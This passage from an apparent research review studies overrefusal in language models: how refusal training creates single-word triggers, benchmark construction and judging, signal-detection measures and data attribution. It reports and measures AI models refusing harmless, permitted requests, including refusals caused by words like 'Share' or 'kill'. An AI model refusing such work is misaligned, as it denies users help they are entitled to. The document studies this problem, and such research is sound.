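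Training on refusal examples alone appears to teach the model a shortcut tied to particular content and also to make it more likely to refuse in general. The second effect resembles that of a reward asymmetry, even though no reward is involved, so refusals of prompts with no alarming cue don't prove that the reward was at fault.

### The wording of refusals

So far we have considered the prompts as a possible cause of overrefusal, but the form of the responses matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* separates a refusal into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts. They varied only the responses to the harmful prompts, using the statement, the rationale or both. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts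 that each model then answered.

| Base model | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 39 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 56 | 49 | 75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 44 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 | 37 | 65 |

Dropping the statement raised the answer rate by 18 to 34 points, depending on the model and the comparison. Compliance with harmful prompts rose only slightly. On one of the two harmful test sets, for example, the Llama model complied with 6 per cent of prompts after training on rationales alone and 2 per cent after training on both parts. Rationales that named the request ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") worked better than vague ones about "this kind of behavior". The Llama model answered 80 per cent of the XSTest prompts after training on the specific rationales and 66 per cent after training on the vague ones.

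Response length doesn't explain the gap, because rationales cut to one sentence were about as long as the statements and still kept most of the benefit. The same ordering held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

Refusals are especially hard to count in this experiment because a model trained on rationales can decline without saying "sorry". The researchers used a language model as a strict judge that also counted evasive or partial answers as refusals. Its verdicts agreed well with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Xue and colleagues relied on a list of refusal phrases for both harmless and harmful prompts, so their method would miss a polite deflection and could count a useful answer as a refusal because it contained an apology.

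A refusal statement causes overrefusal partly because it is always the same sentence. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the Llama model answered only 44 per cent of the XSTest prompts, close to the 39 per cent it answered with a refusal statement. The greeting has nothing to do with safety, but if it opens every response to a harmful prompt, the model can learn to produce it from any cue those prompts share, and the rest of a refusal follows. A rationale on its own has to begin with something about the request, so the model is more likely to learn to respond to what is being requested. Using 15 different refusal statements raised the share of prompts answered to 55 per cent, and moving the statement to the end of the response raised it to 60 per cent.

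The researchers also blanked out one word of a prompt at a time to find which words most affected the model's uncertainty about how to begin its response. They inspected 79 XSTest prompts by hand. For the model trained on both parts, the most influential words were risky in 48 prompts, irrelevant in 24 and informative in 7. For the model trained on rationales, they were informative in 78.

In a further test, the researchers kept the 256 harmful prompts and their rationales, but added a refusal statement only where the prompt contained a chosen word. They did this separately for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", each of which appeared in about 51 prompts. They then tested all five models on 50 harmless prompts per word. This comes close to an experiment that Shuieh and colleagues did not run, in which only prompts with a certain word would favour not answering.

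Each model answered fewer of the prompts containing its own word than the other four models did on average. The gap was 16.5 points for "shoot", 13.5 for "steal", 13 for "drug", 6.5 for "kill" and 6 for "money". A gap of about six points is only three prompts out of 50, so the results for "kill" and "money" are weak alone, but all five gaps are in the same direction. A policy can evidently learn to refuse because of a single word, even when every request it was taught to refuse was harmful.

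*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that responses in three safety datasets were more repetitive than those in general instruction data, though by very different amounts. Distinct two-word sequences made up 20.5 per cent of all two-word sequences in the general data, 15.2 per cent in WildGuardMix, 10.3 per cent in the safety part of the Tülu 3 data and 4.8 per cent in WildJailbreak.

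The same paper reports training a 1-billion-parameter model on different proportions of safety data. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63 per cent with no safety data to 84 per cent when safety data made up 40 per cent of the mix. The paper's table lists these figures as 0.63 and 0.84 under a percentage heading, but its text gives 63 and 84 per cent. Only the increase supports the explanation considered here. If the starting figure is right, most of this model's false refusals had another source, perhaps pretraining or refusals left in the general data.

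### Single-word triggers in vision-language models

The most extreme case involves vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined VLGuard, a dataset that pairs harmful questions with refusals and harmless ones with answers. More than 80 per cent of its harmless questions begin with "what", and only harmful ones begin with "share". Neither word makes a question harmful or harmless, so these patterns are accidents of how people wrote the questions.

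Before safety training, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 0.36 per cent of the harmless VLGuard questions. After training on VLGuard, it refused 4.48 per cent, a rate a developer might accept. But when the researchers reworded the same questions to start with "Share", it refused 91.76 per cent. The model without safety training refused only 0.36 per cent of the reworded questions, so the rewording hadn't made them objectionable. After safety training, the 13-billion-parameter version refused 4.84 per cent of the original questions and 92.63 per cent of the reworded ones. Masking the word "Share" lowered the model's probability of refusing, which confirms that much of the effect came from the word itself.

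These counterfactual pairs show a very large effect without involving a classifier. Testing on harmless questions from the same dataset can miss the shortcut, because they rarely start with "Share" and the refusal rate on them looks fine. The problem also extended beyond that word. On a second dataset, the trained model refused 68.68 per cent of harmless questions without any rewording, compared with 14.72 per cent before training. Rewording the questions to start with "Share" raised the rate to 98.87 per cent.

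Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train without refusals, using machine unlearning, which directly changes how the model handles harmful material. With their better method, the smaller model refused 7.56 per cent of the "Share" questions. A model trained this way mostly responds to harmful questions with irrelevant text, and if it did the same with a harmless question, the response would not count as a refusal. But accuracy on ordinary image questions fell by only about one or two points on most tests, so irrelevant responses to harmless questions are probably uncommon.

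### Repairs through training examples

If refusals spread to whatever resembles the harmful prompts, then training on answered prompts should help most when those prompts also resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing the 22,000 general instructions with 248 of the harmless remnants, each with a proper answer. The table shows the results for the Llama 3 model, in per cent.

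| Test set | Before safety training | With about 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts refused* | | | |
| Ordinary dialogue (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database queries (SQL-1k) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| *Harmful prompts not refused* | | | |
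| SorryBench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Harmful half of JailbreakBench | 80.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

A dataset about one ninetieth the size gave far better results on every harmless test, but scores on the harmful tests were two to seven points lower. The repaired model still overrefused, rejecting more than half of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, over three times its original rate.

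Safety fell more when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The matched examples lowered the refusal rate on the harmless half of JailbreakBench from 67 to 18 per cent, but the share of SorryBench prompts that the model failed to refuse rose from 8.2 to 25.3 per cent.

To check that resemblance was responsible, the researchers replaced the matched examples with their looser rewordings. The refusal rate on ordinary dialogue rose from 21.1 per cent with the original remnants to 54.6 with level 2 and 60.3 with level 3, which is about as bad as with the general instructions. This is stronger evidence for the trigger account than the refusal rates alone, because the researchers varied how closely the benign data matched the harmful prompts and the refusal rate changed with it.

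López-Ávila and colleagues applied the idea to their political model by writing pairs of prompts on the same topic, one asking for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data reduced refusals of new harmless prompts near the boundary from 32.94 to 4.16 per cent, while refusals of their harmful counterparts fell from 91.88 to 87.72 per cent. In a separate comparison, training on the model's own checked answers to general prompts, instead of another model's answers, lowered XSTest refusals from 15.2 to 5.2 per cent.

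Results are less encouraging for prompts that imitate jailbreaks by placing an innocent request inside a long role-play set-up. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models on safe responses to real jailbreak attempts. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of the imitations rose from 22.4 to 83.8 per cent. A control trained on the same number of ordinary benign prompts reached only 32.4 per cent, so most of the rise came from the harmful prompts and their responses rather than from fine-tuning itself. When the harmful prompts were alternated with an equal number of imitations paired with answers, refusals fell to 49.0 per cent, still more than twice the starting rate.

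Lu and colleagues use borderline prompts differently. Their method, DCR, adds a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts at a chosen layer. It pushes the hardest pairs apart most and keeps the later layers frozen. The model doesn't learn to answer or refuse anything during this stage. Because it then represents the two kinds of prompt less similarly, the refusals it learns for harmful prompts in safety training should carry over less to harmless ones.

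For comparison, they added the same 250 harmless prompts to ordinary safety training as answered examples. The figures are percentages of OR-Bench prompts answered.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | With harmless examples added | With DCR first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 | 69 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 | 59 | 85 |

Safety on harmful prompts stayed within two points of ordinary safety training for the two larger models and improved for the smallest. Llama's general ability fell, however, by five or six points on two question-answering tests. The researchers counted refusals with a word filter. Their XSTest scores (93 to 98 per cent answered) are weak evidence because those prompts were in the training data. The OR-Bench prompts were not, so the gains there are more convincing. DCR did not change the harmful examples or their refusals, which suggests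 that at least part of the overrefusal depended on how the model represented prompts and not on mistakes in the data.

### When a classifier chooses the examples

These experiments show that training on correct refusals can cause overrefusal, often a lot of it, but not how much of the overrefusal in commercial assistants comes from this source. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and a simple fine-tuning stage, sometimes with no answered prompts in the data, whereas large developers mix refusals with a very large amount of other training data.

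These results also don't rule out the classifier as a cause, since in many pipelines a classifier decides which harmful prompts and refusals the policy trains on. A classifier that only removes unsafe material may not increase overrefusal. Chen and colleagues used a version of Llama Guard to filter LLaVA's original training data, without adding any refusals, and the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless VLGuard questions stayed at 0.36 per cent. The risk is greater when the classifier also affects which refusals are in the training data.

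Suppose a developer has 200 harmful and 50 harmless prompts containing "kill", so refusal is the right response to 80 per cent of them. A classifier flags 190 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the harmless ones. If the developer discards the prompts the classifier got wrong, 190 harmful and 25 harmless prompts remain, and "kill" now goes with refusal 88 per cent of the time. Every remaining label is correct, so a check for mistakes would find none, but the classifier's errors have strengthened the link between "kill" and refusal by removing harmless examples that would have weakened it. If the developer instead discards only the harmful prompts the classifier missed and pairs every flagged prompt with a refusal, the figure is 90 per cent and 25 of the refusals are plainly wrong.

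This could happen in the pipeline of López-Ávila and colleagues. One of their repair sets contains 11,955 harmless prompts that look dangerous, and it includes a prompt-response pair only if WildGuard passed both the prompt and the response. If WildGuard raised false alarms here as often as it did on PHTest, it would have removed many of the prompts most useful for correcting a shortcut it shares.

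A classifier can also skew the responses towards refusal. Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each jailbreak attempt, had three guards (WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge) vote on them, and used one that the majority judged harmless as the training target. If the guards wrongly flag careful answers more often than refusals, refusals make up a larger share of the targets. Feng and colleagues found that guards treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. This would also skew the targets towards refusal, by letting through responses that apologise first and then help.

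The votes also determined which prompts counted as hard, and training on the hardest prompts increased overrefusal. When Gupta and colleagues mixed in the harmless imitations, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 49.0 per cent of new imitations after training on the hardest half of the jailbreak attempts, and 30.0 per cent after training on a random half. The smaller model refused 66.2 and 52.4 per cent, respectively. Hardness is mostly a real property of the prompts, because it measures how often the model complied, but false alarms by the guards would inflate it. Separating real hardness from the guards' errors would require selecting prompts again with different guards, or having people label the responses on which the guards disagreed.

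## What overrefusal benchmarks measure

Language models now write most of the prompts in overrefusal benchmarks, decide which are harmless, and judge whether a reply is a refusal. A benchmark built this way can share the blind spots of the models it tests, much as safety classifiers can skew the training data they select.

### How researchers build the benchmarks

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand. Its 250 harmless prompts fall into ten groups of 25, and each group resembles harmful requests in a different way. One group uses homonyms, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and another uses figures of speech, such as killing time at an airport. Other groups place violence in a video game, ask for the definition of an alarming word, or ask for a fictional character's private details. The researchers then made 200 harmful prompts by changing the harmless ones as little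 as possible. Without the harmful prompts, a model that answered every request would get a perfect score.

*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces OKTest, which has 300 test questions. Shi, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless questions using words from a list of more than a thousand sensitive ones, then checked and corrected the questions by hand.

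*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) automated nearly every step of building its benchmark. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories and turned each one into five prompts meant to be harmless but still provoke refusals. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as moderators and voted on the rewrites, and those that a majority considered safe went into the benchmark. A small Mistral model answered the prompts that failed the vote, and those whose answers the moderators judged safe were also included. This produced 80,000 prompts. OR-Bench-Hard, the subset that many of the training experiments used, contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three large or recent models had refused.

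Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, search for refusals directly. GPT-4o rewrites a starting instruction in several ways, adding a sinister context, sensitive words or strong emotion, and explains why each version is harmless. GPT-4o then reads these explanations and discards any version it considers unsafe. The search combines the best survivors and usually continues from the highest-scoring one. The score of a prompt *x* is an average over sampled responses *y*:

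score(*x*) = average of [log p(refusal | *y*) + λ × (mean log-probability of the tokens in *y*)]

A small classifier estimates the first term. Llama 3.1 8B writes the responses, and its confidence in them is the second term. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The search therefore favours prompts that this model confidently refuses. The finished test has 582 prompts.

### Refusal rates in 2026

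The older tests have become easy for recent models. In 2023, Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6 per cent. On OKTest, the Llama 2 models refused 46 to 57 per cent and GPT-4 refused 15 per cent. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) screened six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol. The models refused 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and at most 1.7 per cent of OKTest. On FalseReject, a harder set from 2025, they refused 15.2 to 45.2 per cent.

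Refusals also varied between runs. Jordan sampled four more replies to each refused prompt that wasn't harmful. Each model refused between 9 and 144 of these prompts only some of the time. A benchmark that samples one reply per prompt could count any of those as refused or not refused.

Refusal rates can be far higher on specialised topics. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set keeps the task the same but changes the target from an ordinary human protein (benign) to one from a dangerous pathogen (borderline) to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism (dual-use). The table shows refusal rates for seven of the 19 models, measured in May 2026. The last column is the dual-use rate minus the benign rate, known as Youden's *J*.

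| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Difference (*J*, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

Grok 4.20 has the seventh-highest overall refusal rate but the largest difference. Whether a large difference is good depends on the policy. One dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein might lead to a treatment, so refusing the prompt isn't clearly correct.

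Some of these refusals may come from filters rather than the models. Almost all refusals by the four Anthropic models cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter or a few stock templates. They say their result measures Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, not just the model. In Jordan's screening, about half of Opus 5's refusals were blocks by an input classifier.

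The same issue affects newer models. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions at Fable 5's launch. These results are compatible because they cover different topics and because separate classifiers guard Fable 5. Vals AI published one set of scores that included answers from the older model, which takes over when a classifier blocks a question, and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

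A model's refusal rate can fall because the classifier in front of it improved, even if the model's policy did not change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a retrained classifier that blocks many fewer benign biology requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

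### When models decide what is harmless

Suppose a benchmark's developers start with 100 harmless prompts containing "kill", and the model under test would refuse 50 of them. The moderators also mistake the word for a sign of harm and discard 60 prompts, including 45 that the model would refuse. The model then refuses five of the remaining 40 prompts, so the benchmark reports a refusal rate of 12.5 per cent instead of 50. The more closely the moderators' errors match the model's, the lower the reported rate.

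Cui and colleagues found some of this oversensitivity in their own moderators, which flagged prompts because of certain keywords, so they had a small Mistral model answer the rejected prompts. This step should recover prompts like the Python question, whose answers look harmless. However, the same moderators judge the answers, and a harmful prompt can also be accepted if the model happens to give it a harmless reply.

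The opposite error, accepting a harmful prompt, makes a model look worse than it is. In a comparison with expert labels, the three-model vote accepted 96 per cent of the safe prompts and 16 per cent of the toxic ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewrites were toxic, only 1.8 per cent of the accepted prompts would be. This estimate is consistent with ratings from Wu and colleagues' three annotators, who on average considered 2 per cent of OR-Bench prompts unsafe and another 5 per cent debatable.

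Harmful prompts could make up a much larger share of the hard subset, because models refuse them far more often than harmless ones. If 1.8 per cent of the 80,000 prompts are harmful, there are 1,440 harmful prompts. Suppose that 30 per cent of these, and 1 per cent of the harmless prompts, are refused by at least three of the selecting models. The hard subset would then have about 430 harmful prompts and 790 harmless ones, so refusal would be correct for more than a third of it. These refusal rates are invented, but they give a subset of roughly the right size. Some researchers filter the prompts by hand, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a set of 962 OR-Bench prompts filtered this way.

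Selecting prompts because certain models refused them also puts those models at a disadvantage. Llama 2 70B refused slightly less often than its smaller versions on the full benchmark but more often on the hard subset. Cui and colleagues think this may be due to how they built the subset.

The choice of moderators also affects which refusals count as overrefusal. Cui and colleagues rejected Claude 3 Opus as a moderator because it was too conservative and agreed less with the others. Claude models then had the highest overrefusal rates in the benchmark. Many of those refusals were probably needless, but some may reflect a stricter policy that the moderators didn't share.

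In EVOREFUSE, GPT-4o writes the prompts, explains why they are harmless and checks them, so one blind spot could affect every step. Human raters judged 93 per cent of the prompts safe, 5 per cent debatable and 2 per cent unsafe, which offers some reassurance. GPT-4o nevertheless refused 27 per cent of the prompts it had approved. Evidently a model can recognise a request as harmless when given an explanation, yet refuse it when a user makes it. Refusal rates ranged from 12 per cent for a Mistral model to 74 per cent for Claude 3.5, and the Llama model that guided the search refused 65 per cent. None of these figures can be used to estimate how often users would meet a refusal, because the search looks for prompts that cause them.

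### Keywords and model judges

The simplest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues compared this method with GPT-4's classifications and with their own reading of every reply. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused, including partial refusals where the method can identify them.

| Model tested | Read by hand | Keywords | GPT-4 as judge |
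|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 59.6 | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 29.6 | 26.8 | 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 6.4 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

All three methods rank the models in the same order, but the rates differ by as much as 24 points. GPT-4 missed most of the partial refusals. The keyword search counted a helpful reply about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it opened with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster".

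Keyword counts are least reliable when training changes how a model phrases its refusals. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference pairs meant to reduce overrefusal, then tested it on SGTest, a set of prompts based on Singaporean culture. Refusals fell from 14 to 1 per cent when identified by their opening phrases, and from 15 to 6 per cent when identified by a GPT classifier. Training reduced refusals by both measures, but the keyword count missed most of the refusals that remained.

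Keyword matching can work well for detecting stock refusals. In a sample of 150 prompts from *RefusalBench*, a phrase list gave the same label as a panel of model judges 97.3 per cent of the time. In the other four cases, the phrase list missed a hedged refusal.

A guard trained to detect harm is unsuited to measuring overrefusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a needless refusal is safe text, so a guard that correctly labels it "safe" will miss the overrefusal. In the paper's tests on fine-tuned Gemma models, Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower overrefusal rates than keyword matching.

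General-purpose judges make mistakes too. Jordan had two models from other companies judge each reply and counted a refusal in the screening only when both agreed. An author then labelled 100 replies, mostly of kinds where errors seemed likely. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and the author's labels matched theirs on 81. In seven of the other eight, the judges labelled the reply a refusal or partial refusal and the author labelled it compliance. Such errors matter more as refusals become rare. If a model refuses 1 per cent of prompts and the judges mistake its answers to another 1 per cent for refusals, the measured rate doubles.

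Some replies don't fit either label. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that Anthropic models often responded to harmful prompts by suggesting sources of support. Its judge counted these replies as engaging with the request, which makes a safe model look unsafe. On a harmless prompt, the same rule would miss an overrefusal, such as a reply to the Python question that only gives a helpline number. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* avoids this by labeling indirect refusals separately and counting them as overrefusals.

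### Discriminability and response bias

A low refusal rate on harmless prompts can mean that a model recognises them as harmless, or that it rarely refuses anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception and memory, separates these possibilities. If *H* is the refusal rate on harmful prompts and *F* the rate on harmless ones, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

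The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. In signal detection theory, each prompt produces some level of apparent harm, which is higher on average for harmful prompts, and the model refuses when that level passes a threshold. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average levels for harmful and harmless prompts, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means the model refuses more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

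Suppose two models each refuse 10 per cent of harmless prompts, but model A refuses 95 per cent of harmful prompts and model B refuses only 60 per cent.

| | *H* | *F* | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

The models get the same score on a benchmark of only harmless prompts. But if B's developers lowered its threshold until it also refused 95 per cent of harmful prompts, it would refuse about 54 per cent of harmless ones.

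Combining needless refusals and harmful compliance into one score hides how much each contributes. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) scores XSTest by averaging the rates of the two errors, weighted by the number of harmless and harmful prompts. A model that refuses 20 per cent of harmless prompts and complies with no harmful ones scores 11.1 per cent, the same as a model that answers every harmless prompt and complies with a quarter of the harmful ones.

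Many differences between models seem to be at least partly differences in the criterion, the threshold at which a model refuses. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusal rates on toxic prompts and on harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also overrefuses more. A lower threshold would have both effects, though d′, the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, may also have changed.

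*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested this by changing the system prompt while keeping the requests fixed. It used 72 system prompts from eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family has three levels of detail. The study covered 13 models, ten of which were tested on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

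The average criterion (c) was 0.553 with prompts that favour answering and 0.302 with prompts that favour refusing, and all 13 models had a lower criterion with the latter. Discriminability (d′) changed less, and most of its differences between prompt families weren't significant. Prompt family accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8 per cent of the corresponding variation in d′. More detailed prompts also lowered c, from 0.506 to 0.363, without reliably changing d′.

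At a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of harmful prompts from 74 to 82 per cent and refusals of harmless prompts from 4 to 7 per cent. This makes it hard to compare overrefusal rates measured under different system prompts. In XSTest's original results, removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its full refusals of harmless prompts from 38 to 14 per cent.

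The study's comparison of models is weaker than its comparison of system prompts. It reports a d′ of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, but these three models were each tested on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests, and the set shared by all 13 models includes only eight harmful ones. A small Llama model judged the replies without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 replies from the three models. Gupta and Tanwisuth also count only explicit refusals, so a model that answers harmful requests with safe help gets a lower d′. The finding about system prompts, by contrast, also held for the ten fully tested models alone.

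When a model refuses everything or nothing, z is infinite, so the usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. The choice of measure can change a ranking. Grok 4.20 separates benign from dual-use requests better than Opus 4.6 when measured by *J*, but Opus 4.6 has the higher d′ with this correction, about 3.3 against 2.7. This is because Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use request, and z rises steeply near 100 per cent.

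### Results grouped by cue

Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) can't show why a policy refuses harmless prompts if they are calculated from all the prompts together. Suppose two policies each refuse 95 per cent of harmful prompts, with or without the word "kill", and 100 of 1,000 harmless prompts. They have the same d′ and c, even if "kill" causes refusals of harmless prompts in only one of them.

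| | Harmless "kill" prompts refused (of 100) | Other harmless prompts refused (of 900) | d′ on "kill" prompts | d′ on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 90 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Policy B | 82 | 18 | 0.73 | 3.70 |

Policies A and B have the same overall score, but B refuses more often when a prompt contains "kill", while A refuses at the same rate with or without the word, which a reward asymmetry might cause. Grouping the results by whether the prompt contains "kill" reveals B's problem, but finding its source also requires the guard's verdicts on the same prompts.

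Published results show that an average refusal rate can obscure large differences between types of request. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 16 of XSTest's harmless prompts, 13 of which asked for a fictional character's private details. In *RefusalBench*, the Anthropic models refused 10.1 per cent of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6 per cent of benign requests to design an enzyme. Across all risk levels, Opus 4.6 refused just under half of bioinformatics scripting requests, its lowest rate for any task. GPT-5.5 refused 97 per cent of scripting requests but only 57 per cent of structure prediction requests.

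Groups like these still differ in more than one way, so counterfactual pairs are better evidence of a particular word's effect. In an example from Wu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused a request for a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, but answered when the cake was "bold" and could "burst" with flavour. Wu and colleagues chose such examples by hand, so the examples show that a word can matter but not how often it does.

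Jordan's results suggest that newer models also respond to what a request would produce. Jordan started with 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or a script. Each request was then rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model answered the rewritten request in all four attempts. If rewriting had made no difference, about 29 cases would have had no refusals. If the topic alone had triggered the refusals, many should have remained. But the rewrites may also have removed alarming words, and some of the original requests were controversial rather than plainly harmless.

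XSTest is now too small and too easy for this kind of analysis. Five refusals in a group of 25 give a rate of 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 to 39 per cent. Jordan's models produced at most seven refusals across all ten groups. A larger set of pairs, checked by people to confirm that both versions are harmless, could detect a cue even if the model rarely refused. With 200 "kill"/"stop" pairs, for example, a model might refuse only the "kill" version in 20 pairs, only the "stop" version in three, and neither in the rest. Its overall refusal rate would be about 6 per cent, but the imbalance would be unlikely to arise by chance.

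## Tracing refusals to training examples

With enough "kill"/"stop" pairs, a developer can establish that a model refuses because of a word, but not which training data led it to do so. Data attribution methods try to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. For a refusal, this means estimating how the model's response would change if the developer had left out that example. The most reliable method is to remove the example, retrain and compare the responses. Doing this hundreds of thousands of times is impractical, so most methods estimate the effect from a single trained model.

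### Influence functions

The standard estimate is the influence function. Instead of removing an example *z*, it makes a tiny change to the example's weight in training and calculates how fast some quantity *f* would respond:

I(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ)

Here θ are the model's parameters, *f* could be the log-odds that the model refuses the Python question, and L is the training loss on the example *z*. The gradient ∇ lists how fast a quantity rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian H describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, or how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive score means that the example makes the model more likely to refuse. Removing one of N examples should change *f* by about −I(*z*)/N.

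A toy model recognises only two words, "kill" and "Python", and adds their weights to get the log-odds of refusing. Of the 1,000 examples in its training set, 250 contain "kill", and 200 of those have refusals as responses. Another 50 contain "Python", and 10 of those have refusals. No example contains both words. The best-fitting weights are log(200/50), or +1.39, for "kill" and log(10/40), or −1.39, for "Python". These cancel out in the Python question, which contains both words, so the model refuses it half the time.

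The loss gradient for a refused "kill" prompt is the predicted chance of refusal minus one, or 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The gradient for an answered "Python" prompt is +0.2. The curvature for each word is the share of examples containing it, times the chance of refusing, times the chance of answering, which is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 for "kill" and 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008 for "Python". The influence is the gradient divided by the curvature, with the sign reversed.

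| Example removed | Score without the Hessian | Influence | Predicted change in log-odds | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refused "kill" prompt | +0.2 | +5 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| One answered "Python" prompt | −0.2 | −25 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

The "Python" example matters five times as much because few other examples determine that word's weight. Without the Hessian, the two examples appear equally important.

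The estimate gets worse for larger changes. Removing 20 of the 40 answered "Python" prompts would raise the log-odds by 0.5 according to the formula, but by 0.69 if the model were retrained. The toy example also shows that an influential training example isn't necessarily mislabeled. The refused "kill" prompt makes the model more likely to refuse the Python question, even if that prompt asked for help with murder and was rightly refused.

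The Hessian of a large model has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it, commonly with EK-FAC, which works layer by layer. TracIn doesn't use the Hessian and instead adds up gradient products from several points in training, while TRAK uses randomly compressed gradients. *Concept Influence* (2026) attributes behaviour to a general concept instead of a single output. It also reports that probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, perform about as well and run more than ten times faster.

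### A readable rule for refusing

An influence score ranks examples without explaining what they changed in the model. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore fitted a simple rule to a model's refusals and measured how each training example altered the rule. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the rule is a ridge regression:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

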